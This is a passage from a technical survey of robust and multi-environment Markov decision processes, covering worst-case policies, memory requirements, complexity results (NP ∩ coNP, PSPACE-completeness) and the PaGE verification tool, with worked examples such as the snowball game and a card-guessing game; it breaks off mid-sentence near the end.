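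Asadi and colleagues compared this method with an older one that first turns every corner of every polytope into a move in a game. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. On random MDPs and inventory problems, where the number of next states grows with the size of the model, the new method was 10 to 100 times faster on the largest models that both could solve. On a grid with at most three next states per action, the older method was about ten times faster.

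### How hard the computation is

Memoryless policies also make these problems easier to classify. If the controller can guarantee at least 0.9, a deterministic memoryless policy is a short proof, because evaluating it takes polynomial time. If the controller can't, a memoryless choice by the adversary is an equally short proof of that. Questions with short proofs for both answers belong to the class NP ∩ coNP. Asadi and colleagues place the threshold question for parity objectives in this class and show that it is at least as hard as solving a class of games for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm.

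Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies the same question for discounted reward, with polytopes described by inequalities. For sa-rectangular sets, Pérez proves that the question is in NP, again because a deterministic memoryless policy serves as a proof. For s-rectangular sets, the controller may have to randomise, and its policy is then a list of real numbers that may have no short description. Pérez proves only a weaker bound for these sets, that an algorithm can answer the question using polynomial memory.

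### When the adversary can't see the action

With an s-rectangular set, the adversary picks the distributions for all actions at a state together, before it sees the controller's action. For reachability, this can leave the controller without an optimal policy.

The standard example is "hide or run", also called the snowball game. It is a *concurrent reachability game*, in which two players move at the same time. A player hides behind a wall and wants to get home, while an opponent holds a single snowball. The player may keep hiding or run, and the opponent may throw or wait.

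| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | player gets home | same position again |
| Run | player gets hit and loses | player gets home |

Hiding from a throw wins because the opponent has only one snowball. The game becomes a robust MDP if the uncertain parameter is the probability p of a throw, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and determines the outcomes of both actions.

Suppose the player runs with probability ε at each step. If the opponent throws, the player loses with probability ε and gets home otherwise. If the opponent waits, the player either gets home or stays in the same position. The player eventually runs with probability 1, so the game ends with probability 1, and this memoryless policy gets the player home with probability at least 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case value is 1.

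No policy guarantees success with probability exactly 1, however much memory it uses. While the game continues, the player has always hidden and the opponent has always waited, so the only thing to remember is how many steps have passed. A player who never runs never gets home if the opponent never throws. If there is some step at which the player might run, an opponent who throws with probability 1/2 at every step has a positive chance of waiting until that step and then hitting the runner. Success is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure. If the opponent could see the player's move first, it would throw only when the player runs, and the value would drop from 1 to 0.

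Discounting restores an optimal policy. If getting home after k steps is worth γᵏ, the best guarantee in the snowball game is 1 − √(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 0.9, and the optimal policy is to run with probability 1/11 at each step. As γ approaches 1, the guarantee rises towards 1 and the probability of running falls towards 0. But the optimal policies approach "always hide", which has a guarantee of 0.

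The discounted problem also shows that memory can't raise the worst-case value of reachability when an s-rectangular set is compact and convex. Pérez restates an earlier result that some memoryless policy, possibly randomised, is then optimal for discounted reward. In every environment, this policy's probability of reaching the target is at least its discounted return. The best discounted guarantee approaches the worst-case value as γ approaches 1, because discounting multiplies what the controller can achieve in n steps by at least γⁿ. Memoryless policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to the worst-case value. Grand-Clément's learning example showed that the convexity matters.

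In practice, a randomised policy can be hard to justify. Grand-Clément gives the example of medicine, where a random number generator would make part of the choice of treatment. Sa-rectangular sets avoid the need to randomise, but they assume a stronger adversary.

### Long-run average reward

For long-run average reward, memoryless policies may not come close to the best guarantee. Grand-Clément and colleagues show this with a robust version of the Big Match, a game from the 1950s. The adversary first fixes a number p between 0 and 1, and then at each step the controller either continues or stops for good.

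| | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue (this step only) | probability p | probability 1 − p |
| Stop (every step from now on) | probability 1 − p | probability p |

A memoryless controller stops with the same probability at every step. If that probability is 0, the adversary sets p = 0 and the controller never earns anything. If it is above 0, the controller eventually stops with probability 1, so the adversary sets p = 1, which makes the reward 0 at every step after stopping. Every memoryless policy therefore guarantees an average reward of only 0.

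A controller with two internal states can do much better. It tosses a fair coin at the first step, then either stops at once or continues forever, depending on the result. Its average reward is ½(1 − p) + ½p = 1/2, whatever p is. No policy can guarantee more, because at p = 1/2 every policy earns 1/2 on average. The controller needs memory only to record that it has already tossed the coin, not to learn p. If it tossed the coin again at every step, it would eventually stop.

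Policies that are optimal for discounted reward fail here. At γ = 0.99, the best one stops with probability about 1 per cent at each step and guarantees a long-run average reward of 0. This can't happen with compact sa-rectangular sets, where Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that one deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for average reward and also comes within any chosen margin of the best normalised discounted return once γ is close enough to 1.

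A per-step adversary can defeat the coin-tossing policy by making every step after the first worthless. Against that adversary, any policy that depends only on the current state and the time guarantees only 0. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the controller can still approach 1/2 if it responds to the adversary's past behaviour.

### Links between states

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a memoryless policy is hard. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) reports from earlier work that finding a policy's worst-case discounted return is NP-hard for general convex sets of environments. In a rectangular set, the adversary can minimise the return at each state separately and combine the choices. When the states are linked, the combined choices may not form a permitted environment, so the adversary has to weigh harm at one state against harm at another.

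Goyal and Grand-Clement describe a class of linked sets without this difficulty. In their *factor model*, a small number of underlying distributions w₁, …, wᵣ determine all the transition probabilities:

p(s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ,

where the weights uᵢ(s, a) are known and add up to 1. The adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set, independently of the other factors. A single factor can affect many states, so the choice at one state may restrict the choice at another. They prove that some deterministic memoryless policy is nevertheless optimal for discounted reward, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it.

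Splitting each step into two shows why. After the controller acts, a factor is drawn at random according to the known weights, and the next state is then drawn from that factor. The adversary now makes its decisions at the factors rather than at the states, and each decision is independent of the others. This enlarged model is sa-rectangular, so the controller needs no memory in it.

The links in this model never prevent the adversary from making its best choice at every state. The best choice for factor wᵢ is the distribution with the lowest expected value at the next state, and that distribution is the same whichever state the controller came from. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's simplest example, two states must share one distribution w, but an adversary that could choose a different w for each state would choose the same one for both. In general, replacing a factor model with the smallest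 sa-rectangular set that contains it does not change the worst-case value.

In two numerical examples, the factor model's robust policy outperformed the one for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and with the estimated probabilities. Tying the states together does not weaken the adversary, so this advantage can only have come from ruling out some distributions at individual states and actions.

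### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

A common objection to rectangular sets is that they protect against coincidences that would never happen. A rectangular guarantee also holds for any smaller set inside it, but it may be far too low. One remedy is to limit the number of deviations, but the controller then has to count them.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keep the rectangular set but change how the controller chooses among policies. They give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind, where the wind does not depend on how the drone flies. Several policies may have the same worst-case return but different returns in ordinary weather. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy strictly dominates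 it. They look for a best-effort policy that is also optimal in the worst case.

In their example, the controller wants to move from s₁ to s₂, where it earns rewards. Action a₁ succeeds with probability ξ and a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0, so neither action ever works and every policy earns 0. An algorithm that looks only at the worst case might therefore return either action, even though a₂ is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always playing a₂ earns about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always playing a₁.

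Abate and colleagues prove that a policy with both properties always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and that finding one takes little more computation than robust value iteration. But the criterion only breaks ties between policies with the same guarantee. It would not rank policy Y above policy X in the earlier comparison of worst case and regret, because it rules out even a slightly lower guarantee, however much better the results elsewhere.

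It also compares only memoryless policies, although memory can help outside the worst case. For example, a controller might face two doors, each open or locked for the whole run, independently of the other. An open door leads to the target. Trying a locked door sets off an alarm with probability 1/2, which ends the run in failure, and otherwise leaves the controller where it was. Both doors may be locked, so every policy has worst-case value 0. If exactly one door is open, a controller that chooses a door by tossing a fair coin at every attempt succeeds with probability 2/3. One that tosses the coin only for its first attempt, then switches doors if the first is locked and no alarm sounds, succeeds with probability 3/4. The two do equally well when both doors are open or both are locked, so the policy with memory strictly dominates the memoryless coin toss despite having the same worst-case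 value.

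## Reaching the target with certainty in every one of several environments

In a rectangular set, what the controller learns at one state doesn't rule out any possibility at the other states. In a multi-environment MDP (MEMDP), a single transition can reveal how the whole system behaves. A MEMDP has finitely many states and actions, an initial state and a finite list of environments, where environment i has its own transition probabilities pᵢ(s, a, s′). A fixed adversary picks one environment, and the controller knows the list but not the choice. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) give two examples, guessing a fixed password and steering a robot around an obstacle whose position is unknown. Each possible password or position is one environment.

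The almost-sure problem is to decide whether one policy reaches the target with probability 1 in every environment on the list. It would be much easier if the controller only needed a positive probability in each. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024) point out in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* that the controller could then pick an environment at random and follow a policy designed for it. A controller that needs certainty can't do this, because a wrong pick may lead to a dead end.

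### Ruling environments out

Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges illustrate the problem with a guessing game. The game has two states, s₀ and s₁, and starts at s₀. The controller can ask question q₁ or q₂, and the answer is whether the system switches to the other state or stays where it is. The controller can also guess the environment. A correct guess leads to the target and a wrong one to a dead end.

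| Environment | Answer to q₁ | Answer to q₂ | Correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch | switch | a₁ |
| 2 | stay | switch | a₂ |
| 3 | stay | stay | a₃ |

A transition is *revealing* if it is possible in some environments and impossible in others. For example, a switch after q₁ is possible only in environment 1. The *knowledge set* K contains the environments that the run has not yet ruled out. It starts as the full list, and when action a takes the run from s to s′, it becomes

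K′ = {i in K : pᵢ(s, a, s′) > 0}.

The controller can treat each pair (s, K) as a state of a larger model. These are the pairs in which it still has something to find out, up to the second question:

| Current pair | Question | After a switch | After a stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, {1, 2, 3} | q₁ | s₁, {1} | s₀, {2, 3} |
| s₀, {1, 2, 3} | q₂ | s₁, {1, 2} | s₀, {3} |
| s₀, {2, 3} | q₁ | impossible | s₀, {2, 3} |
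| s₀, {2, 3} | q₂ | s₁, {2} | s₀, {3} |
| s₁, {1, 2} | q₁ | s₀, {1} | s₁, {2} |
| s₁, {1, 2} | q₂ | s₀, {1, 2} | impossible |

A controller that asks q₁ and then, if necessary, q₂ always narrows K to a single environment and can then guess correctly. No memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1. In environment 3 the run stays at s₀ until the controller guesses, so a memoryless policy must guess a₃ at s₀ with positive probability. It may therefore guess a₃ at the first step, which is wrong in the other two environments.

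K never grows, because the environment never changes. If an observed transition is impossible in environment 1, then environment 1 is not active and never will be. With |I| environments, K can therefore change at most |I| − 1 times.

A summary shorter than K is sometimes enough. In this game, the controller only needs to count the questions it has asked, because the current state shows the latest answer. After one question, it guesses a₁ at s₁ and asks q₂ at s₀, and after two, it guesses a₂ at s₁ and a₃ at s₀.

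### Why the rest of the history doesn't matter

Two environments may allow the same transitions but give them different probabilities. The frequencies in a long run are then evidence about which environment is active, but they don't help a controller that needs certainty. Suppose the history is a million times more likely in environment 1 than in environment 2. It still has a positive probability in environment 2, so if the policy now takes an action that might be fatal there, it succeeds in environment 2 with probability below 1. In Bordais and Raskin's card game, both card types can turn up in both environments, so K never shrinks and any guess might be wrong. Frequencies become useful when the controller only has to come arbitrarily close to probability 1.

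It remains to show that K is enough. A pair (s, K) is *winning* if some policy, with any amount of memory, reaches the target from s with probability 1 in every environment in K. An action is *safe* at a winning pair if every pair that might follow is also winning. A successful policy takes only safe actions, because if it might move to a pair that isn't winning, it would fail with positive probability in at least one environment still in K.

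Suppose the controller chooses uniformly at random among all the safe actions. In each environment in K, a successful policy reaches the target along some finite sequence of safe actions, and the random choice follows the same sequence with positive probability. The controller stays at winning pairs, and there are finitely many pairs and environments. As in the sa-rectangular case, its chance of success therefore never falls below some fixed positive number, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1, using only s and K to choose its actions.

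The argument depends only on which transitions are possible in each environment, so changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.01 in one environment doesn't affect the answer, but changing it from 0 to 0.01 might. An engineer who is unsure of the exact probabilities can still get a guarantee of reaching the target with certainty, but only if the transitions modelled as impossible really are impossible. If one of them has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the controller may see it happen and rule out the true environment.

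### Deterministic policies

The policy in this proof randomises. A deterministic policy can do as well, but it may have to remember more than K. Suppose that the environment determines which of two doors leads to the target. The correct door opens with probability 1/2 at each attempt, and the wrong one never opens. Failed attempts are harmless and can happen in both environments, so K stays at {1, 2} until a door opens. A deterministic policy that uses only s and K keeps trying the same door, so it fails in one environment. A controller that tosses a coin to choose a door before each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in both environments. So does a deterministic controller that alternates between the doors, but it needs two internal states.

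Alternating works in general. The controller takes the environments in K in turn. For each one, it follows the shortest route of safe actions that would lead to the target, or to a smaller K, if that environment were active. It spends up to |S| steps on each turn, where |S| is the number of states. The controller must remember K, the environment whose turn it is and the number of steps taken, so 2^|I| × |I| × |S| internal states are enough. This agrees with the general bound in Raskin's survey, which is exponential in the number of environments and polynomial in the number of states.

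### Deciding whether a policy exists

Suilen and colleagues find the winning pairs by elimination, much as in the sa-rectangular case. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. For each environment i, find the pairs (s, K) with i in K from which the controller could not reach the target with probability 1 even if it knew that i was active.
2. Remove these pairs, along with every action that might lead to one of them.

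In the guessing game, the first round removes the dead end and every guess that might be wrong. This leaves only the correct guesses at pairs where K has a single member. The controller can reach such a pair from the start by asking questions, so the algorithm stops and the starting pair is winning.

Without q₂, the first round leaves the controller only q₁ to ask at the start. In environments 2 and 3, asking q₁ leads to the pair (s₀, {2, 3}), where the controller can only repeat q₁ forever. The second round therefore removes both pairs, and no policy succeeds with probability 1.

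The elimination takes polynomial time in the number of pairs, but there can be |S| × (2^|I| − 1) of them. With 30 environments, there are over a billion possible knowledge sets. Van der Vegt and colleagues avoid storing all the pairs by working on one knowledge set at a time. The pairs that share a knowledge set K form a layer, and every transition that exits the layer leads to one with a smaller set. The algorithm calls itself on the smaller sets, records only which exits from the current layer are winning, and then solves the layer. A layer has at most |S|² × |A| exits, where |A| is the number of actions, and the calls are nested at most |I| deep. The algorithm therefore needs only polynomial memory, although it may solve the same layer many times.

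This places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the number of environments is fixed, the running time is also polynomial, because 2^|I| is then a constant. Raskin and Sankur had found a polynomial-time algorithm for two environments in 2014.

### Why many environments make the problem hard

Van der Vegt and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. They show that an algorithm for it could decide whether any given *quantified Boolean formula* is true. One such formula is "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. It is true because y can always be the opposite of x.

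The construction has one environment for each clause of the formula, and a run goes through the variables in order. A fair coin sets x because the formula has to hold for every value of x, and the controller then sets y. In environment 1, the run moves to the target as soon as a variable's value makes "x or y" true. In environment 2, it moves there as soon as a variable's value makes "not x or not y" true. A run that gets past the last variable without reaching the target fails.

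If the coin makes x true, a run in environment 1 reaches the target immediately, so a run that continues to y must be in environment 2, and the controller has to make y false. If the coin makes x false, a run that continues must be in environment 1, and the controller has to make y true. At each point, K is the set of brackets that no variable has made true so far. Every sequence of coin tosses has a positive probability, so the controller can reach the target with probability 1 in every environment only if it has a successful reply to every sequence. It has one exactly when the formula is true.

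Looking only for memoryless policies makes the problem NP-complete, which is still hard but probably easier than PSPACE-complete. A memoryless policy is again a short proof that anyone can check in each environment separately. The search may find no policy even though one with memory exists, as would happen in the guessing game.

### A game that requires exponential memory

The controller must sometimes remember exponentially many cases. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove this with a family of MEMDPs that have 2n environments, grouped into n pairs, and about 4n states. The run has two parts.

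In the first part, the controller only watches. At stage j, the run visits either aⱼ or bⱼ. It always visits aⱼ in one environment of the jth pair and always visits bⱼ in the other, while in every other environment each has probability 1/2. Each stage therefore rules out one member of its pair. After n stages, n environments remain, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of remaining environments.

In the second part, the controller has n guesses, exactly as many as the environments that remain, and it reaches the target if one guess names the active environment. If the controller has fewer than 2ⁿ internal states, two histories that leave different sets of n environments must put it in the same internal state at the end of the first part, so it makes the same n guesses after both. After at least one of these histories, the guesses miss an environment that may be active. The controller therefore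 needs at least 2ⁿ internal states, which is 1,024 for a model of about 40 states (n = 10) and more than a million for a model of about 80 states (n = 20).

### Comparison with partial observability

A MEMDP is a POMDP whose state is a pair (s, i), where the controller observes only s and i never changes. In a general POMDP, the set of states that the system might be in can grow. For example, a robot without sensors may start in a known position, but after a step on a slippery floor it could be in any of several. The layer-by-layer algorithm relies on sets that only shrink, so it doesn't work for general POMDPs.

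Published accounts differ on how hard almost-sure reachability in POMDPs is. Van der Vegt and colleagues, citing Reif (1984) and de Alfaro (1999), classify it as EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in exponential time and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable in that time. Suilen and colleagues classify it the same way. The introduction to Raskin's survey instead lists it among the undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

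A small change to the argument for knowledge sets shows that the problem is decidable. K becomes the set of states that the system might be in, given the controller's observations and actions. Although this set can grow, the proof that random safe actions succeed still holds, because it requires only that the number of possible sets be finite, and here there are at most 2^|S|. The proof also starts from an arbitrary successful policy, so it covers policies with infinite memory. An algorithm can therefore find the winning sets by elimination in exponential time.

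Later in the survey, Raskin explains why MEMDPs are easier than POMDPs, and the only problems he names as undecidable for POMDPs are the limit-sure problem and approximating the value. Those problems depend on frequencies, which a finite number of sets can't record.

### An implementation

Van der Vegt and colleagues built a tool called PaGE (for "partial game exploration") on top of Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic systems. PaGE explores only some of the pairs (s, K) at first. It solves this fragment twice, once counting all unexplored pairs as wins and once counting them as losses, and extends it if the two answers differ. A policy that wins from (s, K) also wins from s with any subset of K, so PaGE needs to store only the largest winning sets.

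To simplify the computation, PaGE lets the adversary choose any environment in K at every step, after seeing the action, instead of fixing one environment at the start. Any policy that PaGE finds this way is correct. If no run can return to a state it has left, the change doesn't affect the answer. The environment that the adversary chose last is still in K, so the whole run was possible in that environment from the beginning. If runs can go on forever, the adversary may gain from switching. In the stiff-door example, it can always choose the environment in which the controller is trying the wrong door, so PaGE would find no policy, although tossing a coin works.

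They compared PaGE with two methods for POMDPs, with limits of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. One method explores the controller's possible beliefs about the hidden state. The other uses a solver for logical formulas (a SAT solver) to search for policies with little memory. These are some of the times, in seconds, for problems that have a solution:

| Problem | Environments | States | PaGE | Belief method | SAT method |
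|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a road with a moving car | 80 | 4,000 | 4.4 | out of time | 597 |
| Cross a grid with a hidden hole | 39 | 152 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 121 |
| Cross a larger grid with a hidden hole | 199 | 474 | out of memory | out of memory | out of time |
| Catch a ghost with unknown habits | 256 | 14,641 | 65 | 16 | out of time |
| Exponential-memory family, n = 10 | 20 | 43 | 198 | 218 | out of time |
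| Exponential-memory family, n = 12 | 24 | 51 | out of memory | out of memory | out of time |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. PaGE solved the ghost problem, with 14,641 states and 256 environments, in about a minute, but it couldn't solve one with 51 states and 24 environments, where the controller has to distinguish thousands of knowledge sets. The order of exploration also matters a lot. When PaGE explored pairs with small knowledge sets first, instead of large ones, it solved the larger grid in 6.4 seconds.

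PaGE can also prove that no policy exists, which the SAT method can't. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 81 possible codes and one guess too few to guarantee a win, PaGE proved this in 39 seconds, while the belief method ran out of memory.

PaGE was faster in most of the tests, but it is a specialised tool, while the belief method also computes probabilities. One test was designed to exploit this difference. It has only four states and five environments, so there are at most 124 pairs (s, K), but the exact probabilities of the environments can take infinitely many values during a run. PaGE solved it almost instantly, and the belief method ran out of memory.

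### Requirements on infinite runs

Suilen and colleagues extend the results to *Rabin objectives*, which include parity objectives. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs of state sets (B, C), with C inside B. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it eventually stays in B forever and visits C infinitely often. The controller again needs to remember only K. It eventually has to choose from only some of the safe actions, because others may lead out of B again and again. This smaller selection also depends only on s and K.

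The usual method for a known environment is to check whether the controller can reach, with probability 1, a state from which it can satisfy a single pair with probability 1. Suilen and colleagues show with a small example that this fails for MEMDPs. The example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and one action. In environment 1, the run stays at s₁ forever. In environment 2, it moves from s₁ to s₂ with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays there. The requirement is that the run eventually stays forever at s₁ or eventually stays forever at s₂, which happens with probability 1 in both environments. But at s₁, while both environments are still possible, neither condition is certain to hold in both. The run also can't be sure of reaching a state where one of them is certain, because in environment 1 it never leaves s₁ and K never shrinks.

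The solution is to apply the usual method to one knowledge set at a time, starting with the smallest. A transition that shrinks K leads to a pair that the algorithm has already classified, and if that pair is winning, the algorithm counts the transition as a success for every part of the requirement. In the example, the move to s₂ is such a success, so "stay at s₁ forever or leave by a winning exit" holds with probability 1 in both environments. With this change, the problem remains PSPACE-complete for all Rabin objectives, whereas it is undecidable for POMDPs.

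## Reaching the target with probability as close to 1 as desired

A controller that can accept a small chance of failure can learn from how often outcomes occur, as well as from revealing transitions. In Bordais and Raskin's card game, each draw produces a card of type 1 or type 2, and the probability of type 1 is 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2. After each draw, the controller can draw again or move to a separate state, where it must name the more common type. It can never be certain that its guess is right.

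*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) compares two games played with an ordinary 52-card pack. In the first, someone has removed one card. The player can identify it with certainty by drawing, with replacement, until the other 51 have all appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average. In the second, someone has added a duplicate of one card. Every card can still appear in every environment, so the player has to judge by frequency and cannot be certain which card was duplicated.

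### How many draws and how much memory

In Bordais and Raskin's game, the chance that the majority type is the right guess rises from 2/3 after one draw to 64/81 (0.79) after five. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows how quickly the error falls. The more common type should come up 2n/3 times in n draws. For the majority to mislead, it must fall short of that by at least n/6, and the probability of this is at most

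exp(−2(n/6)²/n) = exp(−n/18).

The error is therefore below 1 per cent after 83 draws, although an exact calculation shows that 47 are enough. To follow this policy, the controller has to count both types until one has come up 24 times, which takes 24 × 24 = 576 internal states.

A controller that doesn't fix the number of draws in advance needs far less memory. It can record only the lead of type 1 over type 2 and guess as soon as one type is m cards ahead. A sequence in which type 1 leads by m is 2ᵐ times as likely in environment 1 as in environment 2, because each card of the lead contributes a factor of 2. If e is the probability of a wrong guess, then e = 2⁻ᵐ(1 − e), so

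e = 1/(1 + 2ᵐ).

A lead of 7 gives an error of 1/129, or 0.8 per cent. The counter has 13 undecided values, from −6 to 6. The lead moves in the right direction by 1/3 of a card per draw on average, so the controller needs about 21 draws to reach a lead of 7.

An even shorter counter works if the controller randomises. Suppose the counter runs only from −3 to 3. When it is at one end and another card of the leading type comes up, the controller guesses with probability 1/50 and otherwise leaves the counter where it is and draws again. This policy has an error just below 1 per cent, but it takes much longer:

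| Policy | Internal states | Average draws | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when one type has come up 24 times | 576 | 36 | 0.9% |
| Guess at a lead of 7 | 13 | 21 | 0.8% |
| Short counter, randomised guess | 7 | 156 | 1.0% |

A policy needs at least seven internal states to achieve an error of 1 per cent in both environments. With k internal states, the odds of ending with one guess rather than the other are a ratio of two sums, in which each term is a product of k transition probabilities, one for each internal state. Changing the environment alters each probability by a factor of at most 2, so it alters each sum by a factor of at most 2ᵏ and the odds by a factor of at most 4ᵏ. For a policy to have error e in both environments, the odds must change by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)², so e is at least 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). Halving the error therefore requires about one more internal state.

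A memoryless policy can do no better than toss a coin, which guarantees 1/2, because the player guesses in a separate state that doesn't show the last card. If the player could guess while still looking at that card, a memoryless policy could guarantee 2/3.

Statisticians studied machines of this kind long before anyone defined MEMDPs. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Hellman and Cover developed a theory of the best m-state machines for deciding between two hypotheses. In *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms*, Yakowitz constructed finite automata that can distinguish the probabilities in any finite set with any desired accuracy.

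The memory needed depends on how different the environments are. If the probabilities were 0.505 and 0.495 instead of 2/3 and 1/3, the controller would have to wait for a lead of 230, which takes about 22,500 draws on average. The controller could still make the error as small as desired. If the probability were 1/2 in both environments, the cards would carry no information and the best guarantee would be 1/2.

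The guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities, unlike a guarantee of certainty. If the more common type in fact comes up only 55 per cent of the time, guessing at a lead of 7 is wrong about 20 per cent of the time instead of 0.8 per cent.

### Regions where the controller can keep sampling

The card game works because the player can keep drawing in either environment without risk. Chatterjee and colleagues define this property for all MEMDPs. A *common end-component* is a set of states and actions that is an end-component in every environment, so the controller can stay inside it and keep revisiting all its states whichever environment is active. It is *distinguishing* if at least one of its transitions has different probabilities in different environments.

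In their example, the controller can move between two states, q₁ and q₂, any number of times. From q₁, the run stays there with probability 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2, and otherwise moves to q₂. At q₂, the controller can also take one of two exits. One leads to the target and the other to a dead end, and the environment determines which is which.

The general method is to return repeatedly to a state and action whose transition probabilities differ between environments, and to count how often a particular next state follows. Let η be the smallest non-zero difference between the probabilities of the same transition in two environments. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(1/ε)/η² samples are enough to choose between two environments with an error probability of at most ε. In the card game, η is 1/3, so for ε = 0.01 the formula again gives 83 samples.

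When there are more than two possible environments, a test like this separates those that share a particular probability from the rest. The controller keeps the group that fits the observed frequency and then faces the same problem with fewer environments. Each test removes at least one environment, so the controller needs only a limited number of tests and can keep the total error small by making each one accurate enough.

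After sampling, the controller takes an exit that may lead to a dead end in an environment that is unlikely but still possible. The almost-sure standard does not allow this risk.

### Loops that only some environments let the controller escape

A controller can also learn about its environment by trying to leave a state and failing. In a simplified version of another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the controller stands at a door. In environment 1, each push has probability 1/2 of opening the door, which leads to the target. In environment 2, the door never opens. The controller can also turn back, which leads to a dead end in environment 1 and to the target in environment 2.

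A failed push is possible in both environments, so it never rules out environment 1. But if environment 1 is active, seven pushes in a row fail with probability 1/128. A controller that pushes up to seven times and then turns back therefore succeeds with probability 127/128 in environment 1 and probability 1 in environment 2. No policy succeeds with probability 1 in both, because a policy that never turns back fails in environment 2, and one that might turn back after some number of failures could also do so in environment 1 and fail there.

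This example needs no memory. Suppose the controller turns back with probability δ at each visit to the door and pushes otherwise. In environment 2 it eventually turns back, so it succeeds with probability 1. In environment 1 it succeeds with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is above 0.99 for δ = 1/200. As in the snowball game, a memoryless policy gets as close to certainty as desired by taking the risky action rarely. This doesn't work in the card game, because the controller needs to know which guess to make as well as when to make it. Memory at the door only saves time: in environment 2, the memoryless controller makes about 200 futile pushes on average before turning back, while the controller that counts its pushes makes seven.

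With more environments, the controller has to rule them out in the right order. Suppose there are two doors and three environments. Door A may open in environment 1 and is harmless in the others. Door B may open in environment 2, is harmless in environment 3 and hides a trap in environment 1. Turning back works in environment 3 and is fatal in the other two. The controller should try door A until environment 1 is very unlikely, then door B until environment 2 is very unlikely, and then turn back. If it started with door B, it could fall into the trap before it had any evidence against environment 1.

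### Deciding whether the error can be made arbitrarily small

An algorithm only has to look for these two ways of learning from frequencies. In any environment, a run eventually stays in some end component forever with probability 1. If this component is not an end component in every environment, the controller can learn by waiting to see whether the run leaves it. If it is common to all environments and distinguishing, the controller can learn by sampling. If it is common to all environments and has the same probabilities in each, the controller learns nothing by staying there. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the controller can already satisfy its requirement with probability 1 inside a component of this last kind, provided that limit-sure success is possible and the controller has taken only actions that preserve it.

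Their algorithm solves the problem for smaller lists of environments first, starting with single environments, where the standard methods apply. For a longer list, it takes four steps:

1. Replace every transition that rules out an environment with a win or a loss, depending on whether limit-sure success is possible from its end state in the environments that remain.
2. Find the largest common end-components. For each distinguishing one, use a transition whose probabilities differ to split the list in two. If limit-sure success is possible for both parts, treat the component as a win.
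3. For each environment e, find the states from which limit-sure success is possible in all the other environments. Among these, mark the states from which the controller can win with probability 1 in e without taking any action that might leave this set in some environment.
4. Check whether the controller can reach a win or a marked state with probability 1 in every environment.

In the example with two doors, the third step marks the starting state because of environment 1. The controller can win there with probability 1 by trying only door A, and doing so does not reduce its chances in environments 2 and 3. Environment 2 would not justify marking the starting state, since trying door B might be fatal in environment 1. When the controller reaches a state marked because of some environment e, it follows the policy for e for a long time. If it hasn't won by then, it drops e from the list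 of possible environments and uses a policy for the rest.

As in the almost-sure case, the algorithm calls itself only on shorter lists of environments, so the limit-sure problem is in PSPACE and takes polynomial time for a fixed number of environments. In the runs built from quantified Boolean formulas, the controller wins or loses after a limited number of moves, so it cannot keep sampling, and limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide. The limit-sure problem is therefore at least as hard as the almost-sure one, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

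Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that deterministic policies with finite memory are enough. For each ε, one such policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment, although it may need memory exponential in the size of the model. Randomisation can save memory, as in the door and card game examples, but it can be necessary only when the worst-case value is below 1.

In the almost-sure problem, where the controller must reach the target with probability 1, two environments with the same possible transitions are interchangeable, so an algorithm can delete one of them. Chatterjee and colleagues don't know whether a similar reduction exists for the limit-sure problem, where two environments may differ only in how often each transition occurs.

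### When the run decides how long the controller can learn

In all these examples the controller decides when to stop gathering evidence. Raskin and Sankur describe a MEMDP in which it can't. At state s, the only action leads back to s, to t or to u, with different probabilities in the two environments, and from t the run returns to s. The run reaches u with probability 1. At u the controller has to choose between two actions, and the environment determines which of them leads to the target. Raskin and Sankur prove that the best policy here needs infinite memory.

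Bordais and Raskin's card game gains the same feature if the game can force the player to guess. Suppose that each request for another card carries a 10 per cent chance that the player must guess at once. The player then sees ten cards on average if it never guesses voluntarily. Asking for another card can't hurt, since at worst the player has to guess with the evidence it already has. The best policy is therefore to keep asking and, when the game forces a guess, to name the type that is ahead, or toss a coin if neither is. If r is the probability that the game continues after each request, this succeeds in both environments with probability

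1/2 + 1/(2√(9 − 8r²)),

which is 0.815 for r = 0.9. The lead can grow without limit, so the policy needs infinitely many internal states. A counter that stops at a maximum lead does slightly worse:

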